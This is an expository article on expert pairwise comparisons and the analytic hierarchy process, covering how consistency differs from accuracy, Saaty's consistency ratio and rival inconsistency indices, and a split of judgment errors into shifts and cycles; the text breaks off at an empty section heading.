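# Consistency and accuracy in experts' pairwise comparisons

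## Comparison matrices, consistency and accuracy

Pairwise comparison estimates quantities that nobody can measure directly. An expert takes two objects at a time and states how many times larger, better or more important one is than the other. An analyst then turns these ratios into a set of numbers, one per object. *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2018) mentions uses for these numbers including the weights of criteria in a decision, subjective probabilities, and the proportions in which to split a quantity. Asking the expert for the numbers directly is mentally demanding and invites bias when there are many objects. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, set out the best-known version of pairwise comparison, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP).

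The analyst who collects these ratios assumes that true values exist but usually cannot check the ratios against them. Kadenko and Tsyganok (2019), in *Comparing Efficiency of Expert Data Aggregation Methods*, point out that people turn to experts where measurement is impossible, so the experts' answers are the only quantitative information available. The analyst can still see contradictions among the answers. An expert who rates A at twice B, B at three times C, and A at only four times C, instead of six, must have made at least one error if true ratios exist. Decision theorists disagree about how much such contradictions should lower trust in the final numbers.

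### Three objects

In *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, Greco, Siraj and Lundy (2021) give the example of a car buyer who compares price, speed and looks. Suppose the buyer rates price as twice as important as speed, speed as three times as important as looks, and price as six times as important as looks. A comparison matrix records these ratings in a square table, where the entry a_ij is how many times as important object i is as object j.

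| | Price | Speed | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Speed | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Looks | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

The entries below the diagonal are the reciprocals of those above it (a_ji = 1/a_ij), and the diagonal entries are all 1 because each object equals itself. The buyer's three answers are therefore enough to fill the whole table.

Priority weights are positive numbers, one per object, that sum to 1 and whose ratios w_i/w_j should be close to the entries a_ij. In this table the ratios equal the entries exactly. The weights are 0.6 for price, 0.3 for speed and 0.1 for looks, and rescaling any column to sum to 1 gives them (the last column is 6, 3, 1).

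A comparison matrix is consistent when a_ij × a_jk = a_ik for every three objects i, j and k. For example, if a_ij is 2 and a_jk is 3, then a_ik must be 6. Obata and Shiraishi (2026) note in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* that this condition holds exactly when the objects can be given weights such that every entry is the ratio of two objects' weights.

Now let the buyer rate price at three times looks instead of six, and leave the other two answers alone. The order survives: price beats speed, speed beats looks, and price beats looks. The matrix is therefore transitive, a condition on order alone: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But 2 × 3 is no longer equal to the third answer, so the matrix is not consistent. (Greco and colleagues call the two conditions ordinal and cardinal consistency.) The columns now disagree about the weights:

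| Column the analyst rescales | Price | Speed | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Speed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Looks | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Each column uses only two of the three answers. One column gives price and speed equal weight, although the buyer judged price twice as important as speed.

Two rules for choosing a single set of weights dominate the literature. The geometric-mean method takes the geometric mean of each row and rescales the results to sum to 1, which here gives about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14. These weights make price 1.59 times as important as speed, speed 2.38 times as important as looks, and price 3.78 times as important as looks, compared with stated answers of 2, 3 and 3. The direct and indirect estimates of price against looks differed by a factor of two, and the method spreads that discrepancy evenly by changing each answer by a factor of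 the cube root of 2, or about 1.26.

Multiplying a consistent matrix by its weights gives the same weights times n, the number of objects. Saaty's eigenvector method keeps this equation for an inconsistent matrix but replaces n with the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013), in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, observe that the two methods agree on any consistent matrix and may differ on others. They can differ only when there are four or more objects.

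In a worse case, Brunelli keeps the answers 2 and 3 but sets the third to 1/5. The first object then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first by a factor of five, so the matrix is not even transitive. Every consistent matrix is transitive, since two ratios above 1 have a product above 1, but a transitive matrix can be inconsistent, as the car buyer example showed. Brunelli compares 6, 4 and 1/5 to show that inconsistency comes in degrees, and the consistency ratio and its alternatives are attempts to measure the degree.

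### Surplus answers

The car buyer needed only two answers. In general, n − 1 comparisons are enough to fix the weights of n objects, provided that they link every object to every other, directly or through a chain. Saaty asked for all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and AHP users generally follow him, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 surplus answers.

| Objects | Comparisons that suffice | All pairs | Surplus |
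|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 36 |

An expert who compares n items by giving only n − 1 linked answers cannot be inconsistent, however careless the answers, because exactly one set of weights fits them perfectly. Contradictions can appear only when the expert makes further comparisons.

Analysts pay for the extra questions because the extra answers steady the result. Suppose each answer is off by a random factor, independent of the others and of the same typical size, and let σ² be the variance of its logarithm. If the expert compares everything with a single reference object, the ratio between any two of the remaining objects carries the errors of two answers, and its variance is 2σ². With all pairs in hand and the geometric-mean method, the variance falls to 2σ²/n. For seven objects that is seven times smaller. (The assumption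 of independence carries the whole calculation. If the expert errs in the same direction throughout, more answers of the same kind do not help.)

Brunelli quotes the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who in 1976 recommended asking more questions than necessary, even though they expected the answers to conflict. *Validity and inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process* describes how people become less consistent as they make more judgements, while the redundancy improves the validity of the outcome, particularly for things nobody can measure.

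Perfect consistency is hard to achieve. Saaty's scale runs from 1 to 9 with the reciprocals, which gives 17 possible answers per question. Comparing four objects takes six answers, so there are 17⁶ = 24,137,569 possible matrices. Obata and Shiraishi report that only 343 of them, about one in 70,000, are consistent. Experts do not answer at random, and their matrices are much closer to consistency than that fraction suggests. But the scale itself can prevent consistency, as Temesi (2006) remarks in *Consistency of the decision-maker in pair-wise comparisons*. An expert who answers 3 and then 5 would need a 15 to stay consistent, and the scale stops at 9.

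### Accuracy, consistency, efficiency and credibility

Discussions of contradictory experts tend to run four different things together.

Accuracy is how close the expert's answers, or the weights derived from them, are to the true values. It makes sense only where true values exist, and the analyst can check it only if someone knows them. Consistency is how well the answers agree with one another, and anyone can compute it from the matrix without knowing anything about the objects.

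*New results on inconsistency indices* (Grzybowski, 2015) gives two small examples showing that consistency and accuracy are different. In one, the true weights of four objects are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. An expert who knows these weights exactly rounds each ratio to the nearest value on Saaty's scale. The resulting matrix is perfectly consistent, but it yields weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The average relative error is about 11%, and the first two objects get equal weights even though the expert prefers the first.

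In the other example, the true weights are 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10, and the expert makes two mistakes, overrating the first object against the second and the third against the fourth. Grzybowski then adds a third mistake, in which the expert overrates the second object against the third. Saaty's index of inconsistency rises from 0.017 to 0.058, but the average error of the geometric-mean weights falls from 19% to 10%, because the new mistake moves the weights of the second and third objects back toward their true values. Both examples are hand-built, so they show that consistency and accuracy don't always go together, but not how often this happens.

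Efficiency is a property of the aggregation method, not of the expert. Kadenko and Tsyganok call one method more efficient than another if, for the same errors in the expert's answers, its weights are closer to the true ones. An efficient method can still return inaccurate weights if the expert's answers are inaccurate. Grzybowski's rounded matrix is the limiting case. Because it is consistent, every method returns the same weights, so the 11% error is not evidence against any of them.

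Credibility is how much a user should trust the combined estimate when the truth is unknown, and it depends on what the user wants to know. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) illustrates this with the order of two objects. If their weights are far apart, a matrix with a consistency ratio well above the conventional limit of 0.1 can still show with near certainty which comes first, but if the weights are almost equal, even a matrix well within the limit can leave the order in doubt. Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of the simulations behind existing limits, which mostly base the acceptable level of inconsistency on the size of the matrix and never on how reliable the result has to be.

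### Whether consistency earns trust

Kadenko and Tsyganok, of the Ukrainian National Academy of Sciences, draw two conclusions that matter here. The first is that accuracy and efficiency must be kept apart. Poor results often come from the experts' errors, so a method that scores badly against known values may have done nothing wrong, and a method that scores well may simply have received good answers. (They reached this view after trying to rank two methods on real answers and finding that the ranking changed from one set of experts to the next.)

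The second conclusion is about the answers. They write that "consistent accuracy" is what counts, both within one expert's matrix and across a group, and that users should treat more consistent and compatible estimates as more credible. Estimates are compatible when different experts' matrices agree. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because one can hold that methods and experts need separate assessment and still doubt that consistent and compatible estimates deserve more trust.

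Brunelli and Fedrizzi give the usual reasoning for treating consistency as a sign of competence. The more rational a person's judgements, the more likely it is that the person understands the problem and is paying attention, whereas someone whose judgements are circular probably cannot tell the objects apart. They are inferring a cause from a symptom, and they claim only that it is likely. Rutka and Smarzewski (2026) go much further in *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*. They call insufficiently consistent matrices "meaningless and unreliable" and want the expert to repair them or the analyst to discard them.

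Consistent answers can all be wrong. Saaty wrote in 1977 that improving consistency does not mean getting closer to the real answer, only that the ratios look more logically related and less random. Expert Choice's *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page from the AHP software firm that Saaty co-founded, warns that some people are "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". It compares the measure to body temperature, since a reading of 104 degrees Fahrenheit shows that something is wrong with a patient, but a normal reading does not show that the patient is well. On this view, a good consistency score is almost no evidence that the judgments are accurate.

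Kadenko and Tsyganok concede part of this. They compare a plain method with one that gives extra influence to sets of answers that fit well with the rest. They report that when most of the answers are consistent and compatible but far from the truth, those answers pull the second method's combined estimate toward themselves, and the plain method does better. Compatibility has the same weakness as consistency, since several experts who share a mistaken belief will agree.

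An example of a consistent but mistaken expert does not refute the claim that more consistent experts *tend* to be nearer the truth, just as one healthy smoker does not refute the link between smoking and disease. How well consistency indicates accuracy depends on the kind of errors experts make. Errors that vary independently from one answer to the next usually produce contradictions, so consistency is a useful sign of accuracy if experts mostly make errors of this kind. It is a poor sign if their errors mostly follow a pattern across all the answers, because such errors may produce no contradictions.

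All of this assumes that the questions have correct answers. Temesi, following the economist Eric Blankmeyer, separates questions such as the relative wealth of nations, where contradictions are a test of the respondent's expertise, from questions about the respondent's own preferences, where contradictions may be natural. Greco and colleagues go further on preferences, arguing that the car buyer who answers 2, 3 and 3 may hold several coherent views at once, and that an analyst who averages out the contradiction discards information about how settled the buyer's preferences are.

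## The consistency ratio and other measures of inconsistency

An inconsistency index measures how far a comparison matrix is from being consistent. Brunelli reviews sixteen and remarks that each amounts to its own definition of inconsistency. Most analysts use the earliest of the sixteen, Saaty's consistency ratio (CR), and accept a matrix if its CR is at most 0.10. Both the ratio and the limit have critics, and a matrix with a single wrong answer is enough to show why.

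### Saaty's ratio step by step

The calculation starts from the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λmax, which takes the place of n, the number of objects, in the eigenvector method. Saaty proved that λmax equals n when the matrix is consistent and exceeds n otherwise. He divided the excess by n − 1 to get the consistency index (CI):

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

Saaty also gave an equivalent formula for the CI that makes it easier to see what it measures. For each pair of objects, let t be the expert's answer divided by the ratio of the two weights, so that t = 1 when the weights reproduce the answer. The pair contributes t + 1/t − 2, which is 0 at t = 1 and positive whether the answer is too high or too low. The CI is half the average contribution per pair. An answer that differs from the ratio of the weights by 10% contributes about 0.009, and one that differs by a factor of two contributes 0.5,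 so one large difference counts for more than many small ones.

Saaty at first proposed accepting any matrix with a CI of 0.1 or less. According to Obata and Shiraishi, this limit had no theoretical basis. Careless answers also produce a higher CI when there are more objects, so the same value means different things for matrices of different sizes. Saaty therefore compared each matrix with random ones of the same size. He filled matrices with values drawn at random from his scale, computed the CI of each and took the average, which he called the random index (RI).

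| Objects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RI | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.32 |

The consistency ratio is CR = CI/RI. A CR of 0 means perfect consistency, and a CR of 1 is the average for random answers. According to Wedley, in *Relative Measurement of the Consistency Ratio*, Saaty asked experts to review their answers when the CR exceeded 0.10, though he regarded values up to 0.20 as tolerable. Sato and Tan, in *Inconsistency Indices in Pairwise Comparisons*, mention two teams that instead discarded every matrix with a CR above a cutoff, which was 0.10 for one team and 0.15 for the other.

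Many users of the AHP apply a stricter limit to small matrices, though they don't all use the same one. *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP* (Garuti, 2018) gives 0.05 for three objects. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (Bose, 2025) gives 0.05 for three or four objects and 0.10 for more.

### One wrong answer out of six

Suppose four objects A, B, C and D have true weights in the proportions 8:4:2:1. An expert gets five of the six comparisons exactly right but says that A's weight is twice D's, when it is eight times D's.

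| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | **2** |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | **1/2** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The wrong answer belongs to two triads (sets of three objects), ABD and ACD. In both, the indirect estimate of A against D is 8 and the stated answer is 2, so they differ by a factor of 4. The other two triads are consistent. For this matrix, the equation for the eigenvalue reduces to λ²(λ − 4) = 4.5, and each inconsistent triad contributes 4 + 1/4 − 2 = 2.25 to the right-hand side. The solution is λmax ≈ 4.249, so CI ≈ 0.249/3 ≈ 0.083 and CR ≈ 0.083/0.90 ≈ 0.092.

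So the matrix passes the 0.10 rule with an answer that is wrong by a factor of four. (It fails the limit of 0.05 that Bose gives for four objects.) The weights suffer noticeably:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Eigenvector weights | 0.438 | 0.299 | 0.150 | 0.113 |

The objects stay in the same order, but D gets 1.7 times the weight it should have, and A's weight falls from eight times D's to about four times. The weights are a compromise between the wrong answer and the others, so they no longer fit the expert's correct comparisons of A with B, A with C, B with D and C with D either. As a result, more than half of the CI comes from correct answers.

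### The worst triad and the circular triad

In 1993, Waldemar Koczkodaj proposed measuring inconsistency one triad at a time. For objects i, j and k, he compares the direct answer a_ik with the indirect estimate a_ij × a_jk, divides the smaller by the larger, and subtracts the result from 1. The index of the whole matrix is the highest value among its triads. It is 0 for a consistent matrix and approaches 1 as inconsistency grows. Users usually accept values up to one third, so direct and indirect estimates may differ by a factor of at most 1.5. In the matrix above, the worst triads have a direct answer of 2 and an indirect estimate of 8, so the index is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, far above the limit.

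An older measure ignores how strongly the expert prefers one object to another. In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith counted circular triads, sets of three objects in which the expert prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík (2024) used the measure in *From Top-Right to User-Right*, a study of where readers like to see labels on maps. They give its standardised form, the coefficient of consistency ζ = 1 − T/Tmax, where T is the number of circular triads and Tmax is the largest possible number. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. In the matrix above, the expert correctly prefers A to D and misjudges only by how much, so there are no circular triads and ζ is 1.

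One measure therefore rates the matrix as narrowly acceptable, another as clearly unacceptable and the third as perfect. The measures disagree because they respond to different features of the mistake, as we can see by changing the one wrong answer.

| Answer on A against D | CR | Koczkodaj's index | Circular triads | Eigenvector weight of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
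| 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.33 |

The count of circular triads stays at zero until the expert puts D ahead of A, then jumps to two, the maximum for four objects. Koczkodaj's index is already over its limit when the answer is 4, but the CR is then only 0.02, because it averages the misfit over all pairs and most of them fit well.

For three objects, the CI and Koczkodaj's index always rank matrices in the same order, because there is only one triad. With more objects, their rankings can differ. If the expert in the example compares more objects, still misjudges A against D by a factor of four, and gets everything else right, Koczkodaj's index stays at 0.75 while the CR shrinks.

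| Objects | CR | Koczkodaj's index | Factor by which the weights understate A against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

(The last column uses geometric-mean weights, for which the factor is 4 to the power 2/n.) The damage to the weights also shrinks, because more correct answers offset the wrong one, which is a fair argument for averaging. But the CR shrinks much faster. With seven objects it is only 0.027, well within the acceptable range, yet the weights still understate A relative to D by a factor of about 1.5. An analyst looking for a mistake, such as a data-entry error, has good reason to prefer Koczkodaj's index, but the index exaggerates how far the weights as a whole have moved because it uses only the worst triad.

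Brunelli says that attempts to define a good index by axioms differ mainly on this choice between taking the worst triad and averaging over all of them. Most indices average, including the geometric consistency index, which plays roughly the same role for geometric-mean weights as the CI does for eigenvector weights. General principles have not settled the choice. Brunelli (2015), in *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, lists six properties that any index should have. For example, relabelling the objects or reversing every preference should not change the index, and moving one answer of a consistent matrix further from its consistent value should never lower it. Koczkodaj's index, which takes the worst triad, has all six, but the properties do not rule out averaging.

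### Random answers as the yardstick

Under the 0.10 limit, an expert's matrix passes if its answers contradict each other at most a tenth as much as random answers do on average. The derivation of this limit does not consider the error in the weights, though some later authors have derived limits from a tolerated error.

Even as a test against random answers, the limit is easier to meet with small matrices than with large ones. Wedley, a management researcher, tabulated the CI of 500 random matrices of each size from three to ten objects. With three objects, more than a fifth of the random matrices met the 0.10 rule. With four, between 5% and 10% met it, and about the same share had a CI at least as low as that of the matrix with the wrong answer on A against D. With five or more, fewer than 2% met the rule. Wedley concluded that it may be too lax for small matrices and too strict for large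 ones.

He then simulated a competent but imprecise expert by generating consistent matrices and moving each answer up or down the scale by a random amount, with the same average error for every matrix size. The 0.10 rule accepted 693 of 1,000 matrices with three objects, 551 with five, and 486 to 493 for each size from six to ten. Answers in the accepted matrices were off by an average of 1.06 steps of the scale for three objects and 0.74 for ten, so a small matrix can pass with worse answers than a large one.

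Lane and Verdini had earlier proposed much stricter cut-offs for the small sizes, 0.0035 for three objects and 0.048 for four. Wedley found that these overcompensated, since only 173 and 382 of the same 1,000 matrices met them. He instead divided the CI by the average CI of consistent matrices whose answers he had moved by about one and a half steps, and he treated a result above 1 as unacceptable. On this measure the matrix with the wrong answer scores about 0.69, which falls in the range he considered acceptable but needing caution.

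Obata and Shiraishi argue that removing one object from a matrix should not, on average, change how consistent the expert looks, since the remaining answers are the same. An index that is comparable across matrix sizes should therefore equal the average of its values over the n smaller matrices made by deleting each object in turn. They prove that an index by Peláez and Lamata has this property. That index is the average of x + 1/x − 2 over all triads, where x is the indirect estimate divided by the direct answer. For the matrix with the wrong answer it is 1.125, and deleting each of the four objects in turn gives 0, 2.25, 2.25 and 0, which average 1.125.

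They also tested 3,000 random matrices of each size from four to seven to see how closely Saaty's measures match the same standard. The CI was far from the standard at four objects and came closer as size increased. The CR was off at four objects but close from five upwards. This agrees with Wedley's finding that acceptance rates are stable from six objects on, although the two tests have little in common. Together they suggest that the CR's problems with size occur mostly in the smallest matrices.

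The property concerns averages, and individual cases vary a great deal. Deleting B or C from the example leaves a three-object matrix with a CR of 0.187, which fails, while deleting A or D leaves one with a CR of 0. Obata and Shiraishi find this useful because the deletions that improve the index point to the objects involved in the contradiction. They add that two matrices can have the same overall value when one has a few terrible comparisons and the other has mild disagreement everywhere.

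### Other ways to set a limit

Bose objects to random matrices because nobody answers at random, so he simulated what he calls logical matrices. For each one he drew random weights, computed the true ratios, and replaced every ratio above 1 with a random pick from the five nearest whole numbers on Saaty's scale. The simulated experts never reverse the true order of two objects, though they sometimes call them equal. He made 20,000 matrices for each size from four to twelve objects.

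His test is based on preference reversals. A reversal occurs when the eigenvector weights of the full matrix rank one object above another, but the weights from some triad containing both rank them in the opposite order. For each matrix, he computed the proportion of reversals and the size of the largest one. He then used a clustering algorithm to split the matrices of each size into two groups based on these two numbers. He called the group with fewer reversals consistent and fitted a formula to predict which group a matrix belongs to.

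The 0.10 rule for the consistency ratio (CR) and the reversal test often gave different results. The 0.10 rule accepted 28% of the logical matrices with four objects, 7% with seven and 0.3% with twelve, while the reversal test accepted about 58% overall. Half of the matrices that failed the 0.10 rule passed the reversal test. Bose reports that his formula was 97% accurate, compared with 50% for the CR.

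Those accuracy figures mean little, because the "correct" labels come from the same two reversal measures that the formula uses. A clustering algorithm told to find two groups will always find two, even if the sensible boundary lies elsewhere or doesn't exist. Bose had drawn the true weights himself, so he could have checked which matrices led to weights close to them, but he did not. His simulated experts also make large mistakes. In his illustration, a true ratio of 1.02 becomes an answer of 3. If a matrix is full of such answers, rejecting it for its high CR may well be correct.

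The steep fall in acceptance with size may not be a flaw in the CR. In Wedley's simulations, the CI of matrices with the same typical error varied widely with four objects and much less with ten, because a larger matrix contains more answers and so gives a more precise measure of the typical error. If the typical error is too large for the limit, a few small matrices will pass by luck and almost no large ones will. Wedley's acceptance rates stayed level because his test mixed matrices with small errors and matrices with larger ones.

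Bose is more persuasive about the sharpness of the limit. He shows two matrices with six objects, one with a CR of about 0.09 and the other with a CR of about 0.10, just over the limit. The one that passes has 13 reversals out of a possible 60, and the one that fails has 4. But the reversal test also misses some errors. The matrix with the wrong answer on A against D has no reversals, for the same reason that it has no circular triads, so it passes even though that answer is off by a factor of four.

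Rutka and Smarzewski keep the random yardstick and apply it to a whole panel. They start from the probability that a randomly filled matrix would pass a given limit on Koczkodaj's index. Multiplied by the number of experts, this gives the number of random matrices that could be expected to slip through if everybody answered at random, and they lower the limit until that number is below one. For three objects, and random answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that a matrix passes a limit ε is

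ε + ½(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

At the customary limit of one third, the probability that random answers about three objects pass is about 0.20. With five experts the expected number of random passes is 0.99, just under one, so the customary limit can stay. With six it is 1.19, so the limit has to be lowered. For twenty experts the limit would be about 0.095, which lets direct and indirect estimates differ by only about 10%. Random answers are much less likely to pass when there are more objects. For seven objects Rutka and Smarzewski check only seven of the 35 triads, chosen so that each answer appears in exactly one. The probability of passing is then the formula above raised to the seventh power, about 12 in a million at a limit of one third, so the limit would need lowering only for a panel of more than 80,000.

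This is useful for estimating how many people in the pool might have filled in the form carelessly. But it is an odd way to judge one expert, because the same three-object matrix could be acceptable on a panel of five and unacceptable on a panel of twenty. Like Saaty's limit, it is also unrelated to the error in the weights.

### Weights that contradict the expert

All these disputes are over how much contradiction to allow, with the weights taken for granted. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, object to the weights. They argue for a "condition of order preservation": if an expert says that A beats B by more than C beats D, the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's to D's whenever possible.

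In one of their examples, an expert compares four objects. The expert judges the first to be 2.5 times the second, 4 times the third and 9.5 times the fourth; the second to be 3 times the third and 6.5 times the fourth; and the third to be 5 times the fourth. The CR is 0.05, which passes. The eigenvector weights are 0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041. The expert prefers the third object to the fourth (5 times) more strongly than the first to the third (4 times), but the weights reverse this order, giving ratios of 3.4 and 3.8. This reversal is avoidable, since the weights 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04 keep all six comparisons in the expert's order.

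They find the same fault in one of Saaty's own examples, a matrix comparing the national products of seven countries, with a CR of 0.08. The answers put the United States' product at four times the Soviet Union's, and Japan's at three times France's. The ratios of the weights are about 1.9 and 2.4, so the order is again reversed, and again other weights avoid every such violation.

Sometimes no weights can satisfy the condition, and the CR does not detect this. Bana e Costa and Vansnick construct a matrix of five objects in which the expert's statements require w1/w3 to exceed w2/w4, and w3/w4 to exceed w1/w2. Multiplying the two inequalities gives w1/w4 > w1/w4, which is impossible. The CR of this matrix is 0.03, lower than in the examples where order-preserving weights exist. Koczkodaj's index doesn't separate the cases either. It is 0.64 for this matrix and 0.74 for another of their examples,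 where such weights exist. The matrix with the wrong answer on A against D also has no order-preserving weights. The expert says that B beats D by a factor of 4 and A beats D by only 2, which would make B larger than A, but also says that A is twice B.

Replacing the eigenvector with another common method does not help. Bana e Costa and Vansnick point out that their criticism applies to every method that does not build in order preservation, and the geometric-mean weights for the four-object example reverse the same two comparisons. Konrad Kułakowski later proposed an index based on the largest discrepancy between an answer and the weights. Brunelli notes that a small enough value of this index guarantees order preservation.

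Garuti, an engineer who defends the AHP, gives a general reply to such criticism, although he was answering other critics, Koczkodaj and Szybowski. In their example, an expert compares three bars of equal length, judges one to be twice as long as another, and gets the other two comparisons right. They object that the matrix passes, with a CR of 0.05, even though anyone could see the error. Garuti replies that the CR measures the consistency of the whole set of answers and was never meant to catch an error in a single one. He argues that the final weights are what matter, and he considers the weights here, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, close enough to the correct value of a third each. He makes the same point about nine equal objects, one of which the expert judges to be eight times another. The CR is 0.04, and he calls the result healthy.

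The same reasoning does not fully answer Bana e Costa and Vansnick. Weights that balance all the answers at once cannot be expected to respect every comparison between two of them, but in their examples other weights do, so the balancing alone does not excuse the eigenvector method. The bars support the idea better than they support the limit. In the nine-object case the favoured object has a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.11, which is more than 50% too high, and whether this is acceptable depends on what the weights are for. Garuti himself suggests a limit of 0.05 for three objects and no more than 0.06 or 0.07 for larger matrices, which would exclude the matrix with the wrong answer on A against D.

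Bana e Costa and Vansnick's own example supplies a stronger reply. They acknowledge that Saaty's weights for the seven countries were remarkably close to the actual national products, even though the weights violated the order of the expert's statements five times. Order preservation therefore tests whether weights are faithful to the expert's statements, and weights can fail this test and still be accurate. The objection is strongest when the answers express the expert's own preferences, because there is then no outside quantity to compare the weights with.

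Sato and Tan tested whether the CR reflects that kind of fidelity in real people. In 2010 they asked 370 students in Japan to rank four political goals directly and also to compare them in pairs. They divided the students according to how well the ranking from the derived weights matched the direct ranking. The average CR was 0.195 for the 250 students whose rankings matched well and 0.223 for the other 120, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Both averages were about twice the usual limit.

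In a second survey, 371 students compared four features of a job, such as salary and location, and later said how well the resulting weights described their preferences. The average CR was 0.207 among those who strongly agreed with their weights and 0.209 among those who strongly disagreed, with no trend in between. The reported significance test is unreliable because its degrees of freedom fit a comparison of 110 histogram bars, not 371 students. Even without the test, the averages show no tendency for students with a lower CR to agree more with their weights.

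Sato and Tan proposed a replacement that adds information from the matrix's other eigenvalues, which the CI loses by averaging them. It clearly separated the two groups in the first survey (p < 0.001), and its average rose steadily in the second, from 0.20 among students who strongly agreed to 0.58 among those who strongly disagreed. It still needs a test on new data, because they tried it only on the two surveys in which the CR had failed, both with four objects. Agreement with a student's own ranking is also a loose standard, as Sato and Tan admit, because a person may be mistaken in the ranking, the comparisons or both.

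## Which errors make an expert inconsistent and which do not

The analyst computes an inconsistency index from the answers alone, so an error can raise the index only by making the answers disagree with one another. For geometric-mean weights, an exact rule separates the part of the expert's error that raises the index from the part that makes the weights less accurate. The two parts do not overlap, so the index does not measure the error in the weights.

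### Shifts and cycles

The rule comes from treating each answer as a measurement. Williams and Crawford (1980), in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, a report by the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, assumed that every answer is the true ratio of two weights multiplied by an error factor. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. If u_i is the logarithm of object i's true weight and e_ij is the logarithm of the error factor, then

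ln a_ij = u_i − u_j + e_ij

An exact answer has e_ij = 0, an answer twice the true ratio has e_ij = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and an answer half the true ratio has e_ij ≈ −0.69. Since a_ji = 1/a_ij, e_ji = −e_ij.

The geometric-mean method estimates an object's log weight as the mean of its row of log comparisons. Averaging u_i − u_j along the row gives u_i minus a constant that is the same for every object, and the constant drops out when the analyst rescales the weights to sum to 1. If m_i is the mean of the errors in row i, the estimated log ratio of the weights of objects i and j is (u_i − u_j) + (m_i − m_j), so its error is m_i − m_j.

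Each answer's error then splits into this shift and a remainder, r_ij:

e_ij = (m_i − m_j) + r_ij

The remainders in every row sum to zero, and they consist of cycles. In the simplest cycle, the expert overstates A against B, B against C, and C against A, all by the same factor. Each object gains in one comparison what it loses in another, so the row means and weights do not change.

Contradictions work the other way round. The logarithm of the contradiction in a triad is ln a_ij + ln a_jk − ln a_ik, which is zero when the direct and indirect estimates agree. The true log weights cancel in this sum, and so do the shifts, because (m_i − m_j) + (m_j − m_k) − (m_i − m_k) = 0. Only the cycles are left. Koczkodaj's index, which takes the worst triad, therefore depends on the cycles alone. So does Saaty's CI. If the analyst divides every answer by the ratio of the two geometric-mean weights, the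 entries become e^r_ij, and this kind of rescaling never changes a matrix's eigenvalues. (The count of circular triads depends on the weights as well, because widely spaced weights can keep the order intact despite large cycles.)

The two parts are also at right angles, in the sense that their squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. Summed over all pairs,

Σ e_ij² = Σ (m_i − m_j)² + Σ r_ij²

The cross terms vanish because they reduce to each m_i times the sum of the remainders in its row, which is zero. Decision theorists have known this split for some time. In *Efficient tensor bases for pairwise comparisons* (2026), Fedrizzi, Brunelli and Caprila call matrices that contain only cycles "totally inconsistent". In *Recursive Multilevel Decomposition of Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (2026), Çarboğa, Koczkodaj and Yaylı start from the same split and prove that the squared contradictions of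 all the triads add up to n × Σ r_ij². Adding up squared triad contradictions therefore measures the same thing as adding up squared remainders.

They then cut the cycles into layers, one for each object that joins the comparison after the second. They warn against blaming a large layer on the object that joined, because the layers depend on the order in which the analyst lists the objects. In their example with five objects, the layer for the last object holds from 31% to 77% of the total, depending on which of the 120 possible orders the analyst uses.

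When an expert skips some pairs, the answers can contain cycles that no triad reveals. Suppose an expert compares four objects only in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. No three of them form a complete triad, so Koczkodaj's index cannot be computed, but the four answers can still contradict one another. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) separates contradictions within triads from those that appear only around longer loops. It uses the combined size of all the cycles to measure how far to trust the overall ranking. In the paper's setting, a small combined size means that the ranking probably reflects a majority view, but not that the ranking is correct.

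The rule is only approximate for the eigenvector method when there are four or more objects. Suppose four objects have equal weights and an expert says that A is twice B, B is twice C, C is twice A, and D equals each of the others. These errors are a pure cycle, and the geometric-mean weights are correct at 0.25 each. The eigenvector weights are 0.257 for A, B and C and 0.228 for D, so the cycle lowers D's weight by about a tenth. The effect grows with the square of the errors, so it is negligible when they are small.

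### Four experts, one set of weights

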